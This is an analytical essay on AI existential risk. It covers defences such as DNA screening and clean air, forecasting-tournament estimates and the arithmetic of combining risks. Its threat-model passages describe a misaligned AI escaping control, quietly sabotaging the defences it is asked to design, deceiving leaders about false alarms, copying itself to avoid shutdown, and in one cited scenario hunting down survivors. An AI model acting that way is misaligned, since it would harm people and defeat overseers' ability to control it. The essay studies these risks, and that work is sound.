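Defences could also make a halt more practical. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that containing an escaped AI might require restricting or shutting down critical infrastructure, which would itself do great harm. A government whose hospitals and water supply could manage for a month without the internet could order a shutdown much more easily.

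### The main defences

Most of these measures would be useful even if no AI ever attacked anyone. They differ more in how well they would work against an AI that noticed them and changed its plans.

| Defence | Accidents and natural disasters | Human attackers | An adaptive AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection | Useful | Useful | Gives warning, unless the AI can tamper with the results |
| Clean indoor air and respirators | Useful | Useful | Hinder any airborne disease, but not other attacks |
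| Screening of synthetic DNA | Little use | Useful against people who need commercial suppliers | Weak if the AI can find a supplier that doesn't screen |
| Hardened infrastructure | Useful | Useful | Slows the AI and helps people cut it off |
| Food reserves | Useful | Useful | Useful until the AI attacks the stores |
| Refuges | Useful | Useful | Weak once the AI finds them |

**Disease detection** already works for some known diseases. In 2022, routine sewage tests in London found poliovirus. Health officials offered an extra vaccine dose to every child in the city aged one to nine, and doctors reported no cases of paralysis. An engineered pathogen might be new, however, and Vitalik Buterin (2025) says in *My response to AI 2027* that detecting one would require methods that can pick out unfamiliar genetic sequences, which standard PCR tests cannot do. Earlier warning would give remote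 communities more time to isolate themselves, and RAND saw isolation as the main obstacle to killing everyone with a disease.

**Clean air** would not depend on recognising the pathogen. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, estimates that better filtration, ventilation and ultraviolet light could cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold. He adds a threefold cut if infected people learn of it at once and stay away from others, and a cut of 1.5 times from strengthening the immune system:

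4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. The three measures together would cut that 18-fold, to at most one new infection per case, so an outbreak could not grow. But the measure that cuts spread threefold would not work against a disease that spread undetected. The other two would cut spread only sixfold, so each case of a disease as contagious as measles would still infect two or three people.

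Some old evidence supports the fourfold figure. During a measles epidemic in 1941, William and Mildred Wells compared Philadelphia-area schools with and without ultraviolet lamps. About 13% of susceptible children caught measles in classrooms with lamps, against 54% in those without. Later trials found much less benefit, probably because the children also mixed on buses and at home. Lamps would have to be in most shared indoor spaces to stop an epidemic. Respirators are quicker to provide. A reusable one costs about $30, so a stockpile for 50 million essential workers would cost roughly $1.5 billion before storage and training.

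**DNA screening** means checking orders for synthetic DNA against lists of dangerous sequences. Members of an industry consortium voluntarily screen an estimated 80% of the world's supply, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024). The paper also reports that the relative cost of human review is rising as orders increase, and proposes an automated system. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes how Wittmann and colleagues used AI to design variants of dangerous proteins that existing screening tools did not reliably detect. They told the developers, whose updated tools did much better, though some variants still got through. People who make DNA on machines in their own laboratories could also avoid screening unless manufacturers build it into the machines. Screening could therefore stop many human attackers, but a capable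 AI would need to find only one of these gaps to get past it.

**Hardened infrastructure** includes spare equipment, manual controls and offline backups. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware wiped computers across the shipping company Maersk, including nearly every copy of the data that controlled access to its network. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken it offline, and Maersk used it to rebuild. Maersk still lost between $250 million and $300 million. A company can keep an offline copy on purpose, and an AI could not reach a disconnected disk without help from a person or a robot, however good it was at hacking.

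Buterin expects software security to favour defenders eventually, because developers could use AI to find their own bugs before release. That is plausible for new software, but power stations and factories run decades-old equipment, and their owners may take years to install available fixes.

**Food reserves** would be expensive but affordable. A person can survive on about 0.6 kg of grain a day, so feeding everyone for a year would take about 1.8 billion tonnes. At $250 a tonne, that would cost $450 billion, or about 0.4% of the world's yearly output. That much grain is well over half of a year's cereal harvest, so governments would have to build up the reserve gradually to avoid causing hunger. Resilient foods such as seaweed might meet part of the need at a lower cost. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* recommends small field trials under simulated nuclear winter conditions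 as the next step.

**Refuges** could protect a few people from almost any disease. About 40 people spend each winter at the American South Pole station, where no aircraft normally land for around eight months. But the station's location is public, so an AI could find it. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, an AI kills most people with biological weapons and then sends drones after the survivors in bunkers and submarines. Many scattered and unpublicised refuges would be harder to eliminate than a few famous ones, but their occupants would still need supplies, which an AI might trace.

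### Would a more capable AI get round them?

Buterin wrote about defences in response to *AI 2027*. He thought the scenario gave an AI enormous powers while everyone else's ability to protect themselves stayed about the same. He argued that if the strongest AI could cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second strongest could install filters and sensors in buildings.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who led the scenario, replied in the discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He agreed that a friendly AI could defeat any particular attack by preparing for it. But he expected the leading AIs to be misaligned and to use their head start to buy up, outcompete or sabotage anyone building defences. Another researcher, Abram Demski, added that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any that people had planned for. People would also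 rely on AIs to design the defences, and those AIs could quietly do the work badly.

Tom Davidson disagreed with Kokotajlo about how easily an AI could get away with that. He suggested that a company could also ask human experts for their best ideas, and be suspicious if its AI had missed the good ones. Kokotajlo answered that the AI could visibly fund many defensive projects and neglect only those that threatened its plans. Few people would see that as proof of bad intentions. Davidson's check would catch a clumsy AI, but only if the people running the company already had doubts about it.

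Davidson also argued that defenders who were six months behind might still have time, because building physical infrastructure takes years. This is a good reply to a takeover that needs a robot army, but a weaker one to a virus or a cyberattack, which needs far less construction than a defence such as fitting filters in millions of buildings. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes the related point that organisations adopt AI slowly, but a human attacker misusing it doesn't have to wait for them.

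The best evidence for pessimism is how little governments do even after a disaster. Yudkowsky said that Covid-19 had not led to massive investment in fast defences or a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. He was mostly right. In 2022 President Biden asked Congress for $88 billion over five years to prepare for pandemics, which Congress did not provide. But the United States did order a pause in federal funding for the riskiest virus research in May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began.

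Defences could still be useful even if they couldn't defeat a superintelligence. In the threshold model, they would matter most against moderately capable AIs, which might otherwise succeed with human weapons. Some would also hinder a stronger AI. Clean air, for example, would slow airborne diseases that nobody has invented yet, whereas scrapping a warhead removes one known means of attack.

Buterin adds that defences could deter an AI that already held a powerful position without guaranteeing a clean human victory, as long as an attack had a high probability of at least partly failing. Deterrence would give people time, but the AI could use the same time to prepare, and waiting would favour it if people let it take over the maintenance of their defences. Buterin says that his measures depend on local authorities controlling physical security, on systems that the AI cannot hack all at once,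 and on a public that the AI has not persuaded to stop defending itself.

Several policy papers therefore treat defences as a supplement to controlling AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls adaptation a "crucial complement" to measures that limit what AI systems can do. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says societies have a short time to prepare while the threats from freely downloadable models are still fairly limited, and that preparation must not replace governing AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests that countries and companies share reports of AI incidents, as rival aircraft makers share accident data. These reports could show which defences weaker systems had already got past.

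### Could AI protect humanity from itself?

Some people instead argue that if humanity might destroy itself anyway, advanced AI could be the best protection available. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk from a popular interview podcast. Five guests argued that superintelligent AI would help solve threats such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change, and so was more likely to save humanity than to destroy it.

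That conclusion follows only if the existing dangers are large, AI can reduce them, and it does so without creating a bigger danger of its own. Many people who fear AI would accept the first two premises. The third requires the AI to be aligned, or at least under reliable control, which is the point in dispute.

A good record of preventing wars would not show that an AI was aligned. A misaligned AI that still depended on human industry would also have reason to prevent a nuclear war, and might do it very well for years. To warn leaders about a false alarm, an AI would need to see their data and have their trust, and it could use both to convince them that a false alarm was a real attack.

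Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the fullest case for accepting the risk. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since people who never build it will still die of disease and old age and still face wars and new weapons. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that AI could cure ageing and raise this to 1,400. If *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone at once, building it lengthens the average life when:

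(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

The condition holds for any risk below about 97%, but almost all of the benefit comes from curing ageing and very little from reducing the risks humans pose to themselves. Suppose people would live another 40 years on average if they faced only ordinary causes of death, and that human-made dangers add a 0.1% chance each year of killing everyone. Those dangers would reduce the average to about 38.5 years. By the same test, an AI that removed them but did nothing about ageing would be worth a risk of only about 4%.

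In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today. Bostrom says he leaves people who might live later for future work. Häggström also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

When survival is the only goal, the choice is less about whether to build superintelligence than about when. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others, and to increase it if the risk from AI is low. The result also depends on how much safer AI becomes during the delay. Let *h* be the chance that something else destroys humanity in the coming year, *p* the risk from building superintelligence now, and *p′* the risk from building it a year later. Waiting is safer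 when:

(1 − *h*) × (1 − *p′*) > 1 − *p*

If *h* is 0.1% and *p* is 10%, a year's delay is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk from AI to about 9.9%. Safety researchers could plausibly achieve that in a year. A badly designed pause might not reduce the risk that much, for example if it let a less careful developer take the lead, or if developers stockpiled chips during the pause and then moved faster. Bostrom and McAleese both warn that delay can backfire.

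Better defences against war and disease would reduce *h*, making it safer to wait. If they halved it to 0.05%, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk from AI by only about 0.045 percentage points instead of 0.09. People could get some of this protection without superintelligence, by using more limited AI to design vaccines and find software flaws. McAleese recommends developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, which would help whether the greater threat turned out to be AI or people.

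## What should human vulnerability do to estimates of existential risk?

Evidence that humanity is easy to destroy should raise one factor in an estimate of AI risk, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a misaligned AI will try to destroy or overpower humanity this century, and a 50% chance that it will succeed if it tries, so she estimates the risk at 5%. If she then reads about the false alarms of the Cold War and raises her estimate of the chance of success to 70%, her estimate of the risk rises to 7%.

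Going from 50% to 70% means going from even odds to 7 to 3, so she has multiplied the odds of success by 7/3. Other people who found the evidence equally strong would multiply their own odds by the same amount, with very different results. These numbers are invented too.

| Forecaster | Chance of an attempt | Chance of success | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts that an AI could win | 50% | 10%, rising to 21% | 5%, rising to 10% |
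| Doubts that an AI would try | 0.1% | 50%, rising to 70% | 0.05%, rising to 0.07% |
| Thinks success almost certain | 50% | 98%, rising to 99.1% | 49%, rising to 49.6% |

The evidence doubles the first forecaster's estimate. The second still sees a tiny risk, because human fragility does not make an AI hostile, and the third's estimate hardly changes. The total risk cannot exceed the chance of an attempt, so someone who puts the chance of success at 10% can raise their estimate at most tenfold, and someone who puts it at 50% can at most double theirs. The increase could be larger if better odds make an AI more likely to try.

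Few published estimates separate the steps well enough to apply this test. One that does is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose numbers Hadshar sets out in a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that by 2070 people could build AI systems able to plan and act strategically, and an 80% chance that they would have strong incentives to do so. He put the chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones at 40%. Finally, he gave a 65% chance that some systems would then seek power in ways that did enormous damage, say over a trillion dollars' worth:

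0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 14%

His estimate for existential catastrophe by 2070 was 5%, which implies about a 36% chance that AIs seeking power on that scale would go on to cause one. That chance depends on how well people can resist as well as on how capable the AIs are. If new evidence about human vulnerability raised it to 60%, his total would rise to about 8%. Even raising it to 100% would only bring the total to 14%.

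### The 2022 tournament

The largest forecasting tournament on existential risk, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In it, 169 people made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds (Karger et al., 2023, *Forecasting existential risks*). They included 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on short-run questions, mostly about geopolitics, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general.

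The tournament used the 10% threshold for a catastrophe and counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. The organisers asked about deadly pathogens in surveys separate from the main tournament, because they worried that detailed discussion might spread dangerous ideas. These are the median forecasts for 2100, with extinction as a share of catastrophe worked out from them.

| Cause | Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
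|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |
| Pathogens, engineered and natural | Superforecasters | 1.8% | 0.012% | 0.7% |
| Any cause | Superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 11% |
| Any cause | All experts | 20% | 6% | 30% |

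People sometimes quote the bottom two rows as if they were about AI. Even Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, did so from memory in an interview published as Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). He gave 6% and 1% as the forecasts for extinction caused by AI.

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but they thought AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that they expected some people to survive a nuclear war because many live far from the likely targets. Some forecasters made a similar point about AI, but others replied that an AI might need to succeed only once, or might improve itself until it had weapons nobody has now.

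The last column roughly shows how much danger forecasters thought AI would add to existing risks. If an AI catastrophe were simply a nuclear war started by AI, it should end in extinction about as often as any other nuclear war, which is roughly 2% of the time on the superforecasters' figures. Their figure for AI is 18%. If half of AI catastrophes were nuclear wars of this kind, the other half would have to end in extinction about 34% of the time for the average to be 18%. The forecasters seem to have had in mind either much deadlier weapons or an attacker that goes after the survivors.

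The exact percentages mean little, because a ratio of medians is not the median of people's ratios. For example, three forecasters might put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 20%, and the chance of extinction at 0.5%, 1% and 0.2%, in the same order. The medians are 2% and 0.5%, which gives a ratio of 25%. But two of the three think that half of all catastrophes would end in extinction, and the third thinks 1% would, so the median ratio is 50% and nobody believes 25%. The gap between AI and nuclear war in the table is still wide enough that it probably reflects a real difference of opinion, at least among the superforecasters.

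With the same caution, the table also suggests where experts and superforecasters disagreed. On nuclear war, the experts' estimate was twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe and seven times theirs for extinction. Most of that disagreement was about whether humanity would survive a catastrophe, and the institute suspects that differing views about nuclear winter explain it. On AI, the experts' estimate was already more than five times as high for catastrophe, and about eight times as high for extinction. Better evidence about human survival could therefore settle much of the dispute about nuclear war, but it would leave most of the dispute about AI unresolved.

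### Is it really about AI?

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Karger suggests that this might come from an underlying belief about how fragile or resilient the world is. If he is right, many people had already included human vulnerability in their AI forecasts, perhaps without noticing. A forecaster's worries about all three dangers may therefore not be three independent pieces of evidence that the world is fragile.

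The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about existential risk is common in that movement. Experts who did not take the subject seriously would also have had little reason to spend months on it.

Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend heavily on how the question is put. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people who gave their answers as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. An employee of the institute expected the effect to be weaker among tournament participants, because they were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect could make a figure like 0.074% several times higher or lower.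 Forecasters' ranking of the dangers is therefore probably more trustworthy than the probabilities they gave.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay participants for accurate forecasts, so they rewarded them partly for predicting what the others would say. The fifth of superforecasters who were best at this gave a median estimate of 0.088% for extinction caused by AI, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small social group who have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so their skill at this may come from knowing their colleagues. This evidence alone does not show that the lower estimate is more accurate.

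### How well have the forecasts held up?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate, and that neither group's individual forecasts had beaten the simple assumption that nothing would change. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's.

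Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance of happening so soon, and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. But forecasters overestimated progress in green technology, expecting hydrogen made with renewable power to be far cheaper by 2024 than it was.

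This gives little reason to side with the more worried experts. People who did well on the short-run questions did not hold noticeably different views about existential risk from those who did badly. The questions also had nothing to do with how many people would survive a catastrophe, so a superforecaster could have been wrong about the speed of AI progress and still be right that it is very hard to kill everyone.

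The error matters most in estimating the chance that a dangerous AI will exist in time to attempt anything this century. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or something that changed the world as much. Among superforecasters who answered, the median chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% for extinction caused by AI to 1%, though the second question did not specify a cause. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Assuming AGI by 2070 thus multiplied the superforecasters' figure by more than four, while the invented forecaster who read about Cold War false alarms multiplied hers by 1.4.

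In a 2023 follow-up project, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI discussed their differences for two months. The sceptics put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, and the concerned group put it at 25%. But the two groups nearly agreed that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically important fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%.

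The two sides also gave surprisingly similar forecasts for the distant future. Over the next thousand years, sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction or another very bad outcome, such as the loss of half the population along with a large fall in wellbeing. The concerned group said 40%. Few of the sceptics seem to have thought humanity was too robust for AI ever to do it serious harm, and they mainly thought that the harm would come later.

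Karger says participants put in perhaps 50 to 100 hours each and understood one another's arguments well, but hardly changed their views. The organisers looked for events before 2030 that might bring the groups' estimates closer, and the best one they found would have narrowed the gap by only about one percentage point on average. One such event was an independent evaluator concluding that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. That would have raised the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%, though they thought it very unlikely.

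### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports newer forecasts from LEAP, the institute's expert panel. In May and June 2026, panellists estimated the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity. They gave one estimate for the institute's slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and another for its rapid scenario, in which AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans.

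| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century | 30% | 67% |

Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The institute calculated AI's share for each person before taking the median, which avoids the problem with ratios in the tournament table.

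The experts may have thought that faster AI progress would add a new danger without much changing the old ones. With rapid progress, subtracting the median AI risk of 10% from the median total of 15% leaves 5% for other causes. With slow progress, if the 2% risk from AI is 30% of the total, the total is a little under 7%, which again leaves about 5% for other causes. This is only a guess, because medians across a group need not add up the way one person's estimates should.

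Estimates of catastrophic risk depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. The University of Queensland (2026) reported in June that experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results within five years if nobody acted to reduce them. LEAP's estimate was far lower, at 1% by 2030 even in the rapid scenario, but its threshold was about 800 times as many deaths. The Queensland study counted an event as catastrophic if it killed a million people, cost $100 billion, or brought down democracy and civil rights around the world. When LEAP asked about an AI-driven event that killed 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert gave it a 62% chance. Humanity is obviously vulnerable to disasters of that size, but we can infer very little about the risk of extinction from how likely they are.

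### Counting the same war twice

LEAP's panellists disagreed partly about what would happen and partly about what would count as an AI catastrophe. Those who gave AI a large share of the risk argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others thought that nuclear war and pandemics remained large dangers in their own right.

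Suppose that over the next century there is a 4% chance of a catastrophic nuclear war that humans start, a 2% chance of one that an AI starts, and a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe without nuclear weapons. Suppose also that at most one of these happens. An expert on nuclear war would correctly report a risk of 6%, and an expert on AI would correctly report 5%. Adding their figures gives 11% instead of the true total of 9%, because it counts the 2% risk of a nuclear war that an AI starts twice.

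In this example, AI can look like the main danger or a lesser one, depending on how we classify the war. If we attribute the war to whoever started it, AI accounts for 5 of the 9 percentage points, or 56%. If we count it with other nuclear wars, AI accounts for 3 of the 9, or 33%. Two people could therefore agree about every possible event and still disagree about AI's share.

Many cases will be less clear, such as a war in which AI advice made leaders slightly hastier. Epidemiologists face a similar problem with smoking, since they often cannot tell whether a particular smoker would have got lung cancer anyway. They compare the number of cases with the number they would expect if nobody smoked. In the same way, if AI raised the chance of nuclear war from 4% to 6%, it would be responsible for a third of the risk, even if nobody could tell which wars it had caused. Estimating the background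 risk, here 4%, is therefore also useful in practice because it makes this calculation possible.

The tournament's AI and nuclear figures could overlap, because forecasters named nuclear and biological weapons among the ways an AI might cause a catastrophe. If they do, the separate risks should add up to more than the total, but they add up to less. The superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters such as asteroids sum to about 8% for catastrophe, compared with the 9% they gave when asked for a total. For extinction, they sum to 0.47%, compared with a total of 1%. This doesn't rule out double counting, because the forecasters may have left room for causes that nobody had named, or may have been inconsistent, and either could hide a good deal of overlap.

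According to Williams, the tournament's biological experts put the chance of extinction from pathogens at 1.01%, more than 80 times the superforecasters' figure, although only seven of them answered. Yet the two groups gave fairly similar forecasts for the events the tournament asked about, such as laboratory escapes and attacks by states or other groups. Williams suggests that the experts might have been thinking of a scenario those questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on purpose. If they included that scenario, part of their estimate is also an estimate of AI risk.

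### Adding risks together

Once each event belongs to only one cause, the usual way to combine two risks is to work out the chance of avoiding both. If *a* and *b* are the chances of the two disasters, and neither affects the other, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

With *a* at 10% and *b* at 5%, this comes to 14.5%. Adding them gives 15%, which counts the 0.5% chance of both disasters twice.

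The formula goes wrong when the two disasters share a cause. War between great powers is the obvious candidate. The concerned forecasters in the 2023 project said that such a war would greatly raise their estimate of the risk from AI, and Karger thinks this may be because governments at war would pour money into it. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a great-power war. If it happens, a nuclear catastrophe and an AI catastrophe each have a 30% chance, and if it does not, each has a 2% chance. Overall, each has a 7.6% chance:

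0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 7.6%

Treating the disasters as independent would give a 14.6% chance of at least one. The true figure is 13.4%, because they tend to occur in the same futures. But the chance of suffering both is 1.8%, three times what independence would imply. A shared cause therefore makes humanity slightly more likely to avoid both disasters, but much more likely to face both at once. The second effect could easily matter more for extinction. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* draws on work arguing that shocks that arrive together multiply each other's effects and can cause irreversible change.

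The formula can also fail when one disaster prevents the other, as with extinction, which can happen only once. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction and a 5% chance that something else will, the total is 15%, because the two outcomes exclude each other. If the forecaster means that AI would have a 10% chance of causing extinction provided nothing else caused it first, the formula is right and the total is 14.5%. The tournament asked for the first kind of number. The difference is small here, but for someone who put both risks at 50%, extinction would be certain on the first reading and 75% likely on the second.

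Smaller disasters can get in the way too. If a nuclear war wrecked the world's chip factories, it might delay advanced AI for decades. Suppose such a war has a 20% chance of happening early in the century and would cut the risk from AI during the rest of it from 10% to 2%. The risk from AI is then:

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%

Nobody should find this comforting, since the risk falls only because a terrible war might come first.

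### Does a high background risk make AI more dangerous?

It is natural to think that if humans are likely to destroy themselves, an AI must be likely to succeed at destroying them. Whether that follows depends on why the background risk is high. Consider two worlds, again with invented numbers. In the first, leaders are reckless and there is a 20% chance of nuclear war this century, but only a 1% chance that a war would kill everyone. In the second, leaders are careful and the chance of war is 0.5%, but a war would kill everyone 40% of the time. The background risk is the same in both:

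0.20 × 0.01 = 0.005 × 0.40 = 0.2%

An AI that could start a nuclear war would be far more dangerous in the second world, where the war alone might be enough to cause extinction. In the first world, the war would bring the AI only a little closer to causing extinction. Reckless leaders would make it easier for an AI to provoke the war, so the first number still matters, but much more for civilisational collapse than for extinction. The tournament's figures suggest that the real world is more like the first one.

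Background risk affects AI's share of the total, which can make that share misleading. In the rapid scenario, AI accounts for 10 of LEAP's 15 percentage points. If nuclear war and pandemics turned out to be three times as dangerous as previously thought, the total would rise to about 25% and AI's share would fall from 67% to 40%, even though AI would be just as dangerous as before. A government deciding how much to spend on AI safety should consider the 10% risk from AI and how much its spending could reduce it.

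### What well-known estimates assume

The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates illustrate how little a view about existing weapons may have to do with a view about AI. His 2020 book *The Precipice* put the existential risk at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, and 1 in 6 from all causes together. Ord has since explained that he gave nuclear war a low figure partly because there was no known way for today's arsenals to cause extinction, and no solid account of how they could end civilisation for good.

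Ord thought humanity fairly robust against the weapons it already has, but still rated AI a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war. The superforecasters rated it about five times as dangerous. Ord's AI estimate is based mostly on AI agents that outmanoeuvre people, as in the scenarios of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, rather than on missiles, and his definition of existential catastrophe includes futures in which humans survive but permanently lose control. Showing that some islanders would live through a nuclear winter should therefore hardly change his estimate, whereas showing that people could reliably retake control from an AI should lower it a great deal.

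The boundaries between Ord's categories are less clear. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* finds an ambiguity in what he means by the risk from "unaligned AI". For example, a plague engineered by an AI might belong under AI or under pandemics, and his estimates for both are large enough for the choice to matter.

Ord also distinguishes risks that have changed from risks that people have merely learned more about. Countries have cut their expected greenhouse gas emissions, which lowered the risk from extreme warming. Scientists have also become more confident that the climate is not extremely sensitive to those gases, which lowered the estimate of a risk that had always been smaller than people feared. Estimates of AI risk can change in both ways too, because people can become more or less vulnerable, or learn more about how vulnerable they already are. If states build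 more warheads, as Ord expects, an AI that gained control of them could do more damage. Covid-19 mostly changed what people knew. It exposed weak institutions and political divisions, but it also showed that scientists could produce several vaccines within a year, much faster than most experts had expected. Someone who had already taken account of both those weaknesses and that scientific ability should not have changed their estimate.

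A different approach starts with the ways humanity might survive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable any AI that would.

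Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. To find the probability, they estimate how likely each story is to fail given that the earlier ones have failed, and multiply. If each has a 50% chance of saving humanity, the risk is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

If each story has a 90% chance of being true, the risk is only 1 in 10,000, and if each has a 10% chance, the risk is about 66%. They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Someone who gives the first two stories together an 80% chance must give the other two together more than a 75% chance to get the risk below 5%.

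This calculation has no separate term for human vulnerability. Cappelen and colleagues define "extremely powerful" AI as having the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival, so an AI that tried to destroy humanity and proved too weak would count as a success for the first story. That is a reasonable way to organise the argument, but it relies on an unstated assumption about how much power is enough. If humanity is fragile, a less capable AI would count as extremely powerful, and scientific barriers would be less likely to stop AI development before that point. Lowering the first story's probability from 50% to 30% for that reason would raise the risk from 6.25% to 8.75%. In the threshold model, this corresponds to lowering the capability an AI needs.

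The method also tends to give a lower risk estimate the more survival stories it includes. Cappelen and colleagues accept that there may be more than their four. Adding a fifth with a 50% chance, perhaps that people win a long fight against an AI that had at first overpowered them, would halve the risk to about 3%. This is fair if the fifth story is that likely after the other four have failed. But if science, politics, alignment and oversight had all failed, a last-minute victory might be much less likely than 50%, a figure people often give when they feel unsure. Their definition of doom also differs from Ord's. It includes a drastic and lasting fall in population and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but excludes AI having political control over humans who otherwise live as they like. And they consider the next few thousand years, which makes a permanent ban or scientific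 barrier much less plausible than it would be over this century.

Personal estimates usually come as a single number. Axios collected several in September 2026. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance of doom at 99.99%. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said 10 to 25%, Elon Musk about 20%, and Geoffrey Hinton 10 to 20%. Hinton added that anyone giving such a figure is making a wild guess. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, and others include collapse or the loss of control.

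Vulnerability cannot matter to Yampolskiy's estimate, because the chance of an attempt and the chance of success must both be close to 100%. The other estimates are compatible with almost any view. A figure of 20% might mean a 25% chance of an attempt and an 80% chance that it succeeds, or an 80% chance of an attempt and a 25% chance that it succeeds. Learning that humans are as fragile as possible could raise the estimate only to 25% in the first case but to 80% in the second, where good defences could also lower it far more.

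Yann LeCun, another pioneer of modern AI, made the more modest claim to Axios's readers that doom from AI is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Many of the tournament's superforecasters might have agreed if he meant a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, though their median estimate for nuclear weapons was only about twice their median for AI. If he meant human extinction, their median was higher for AI.
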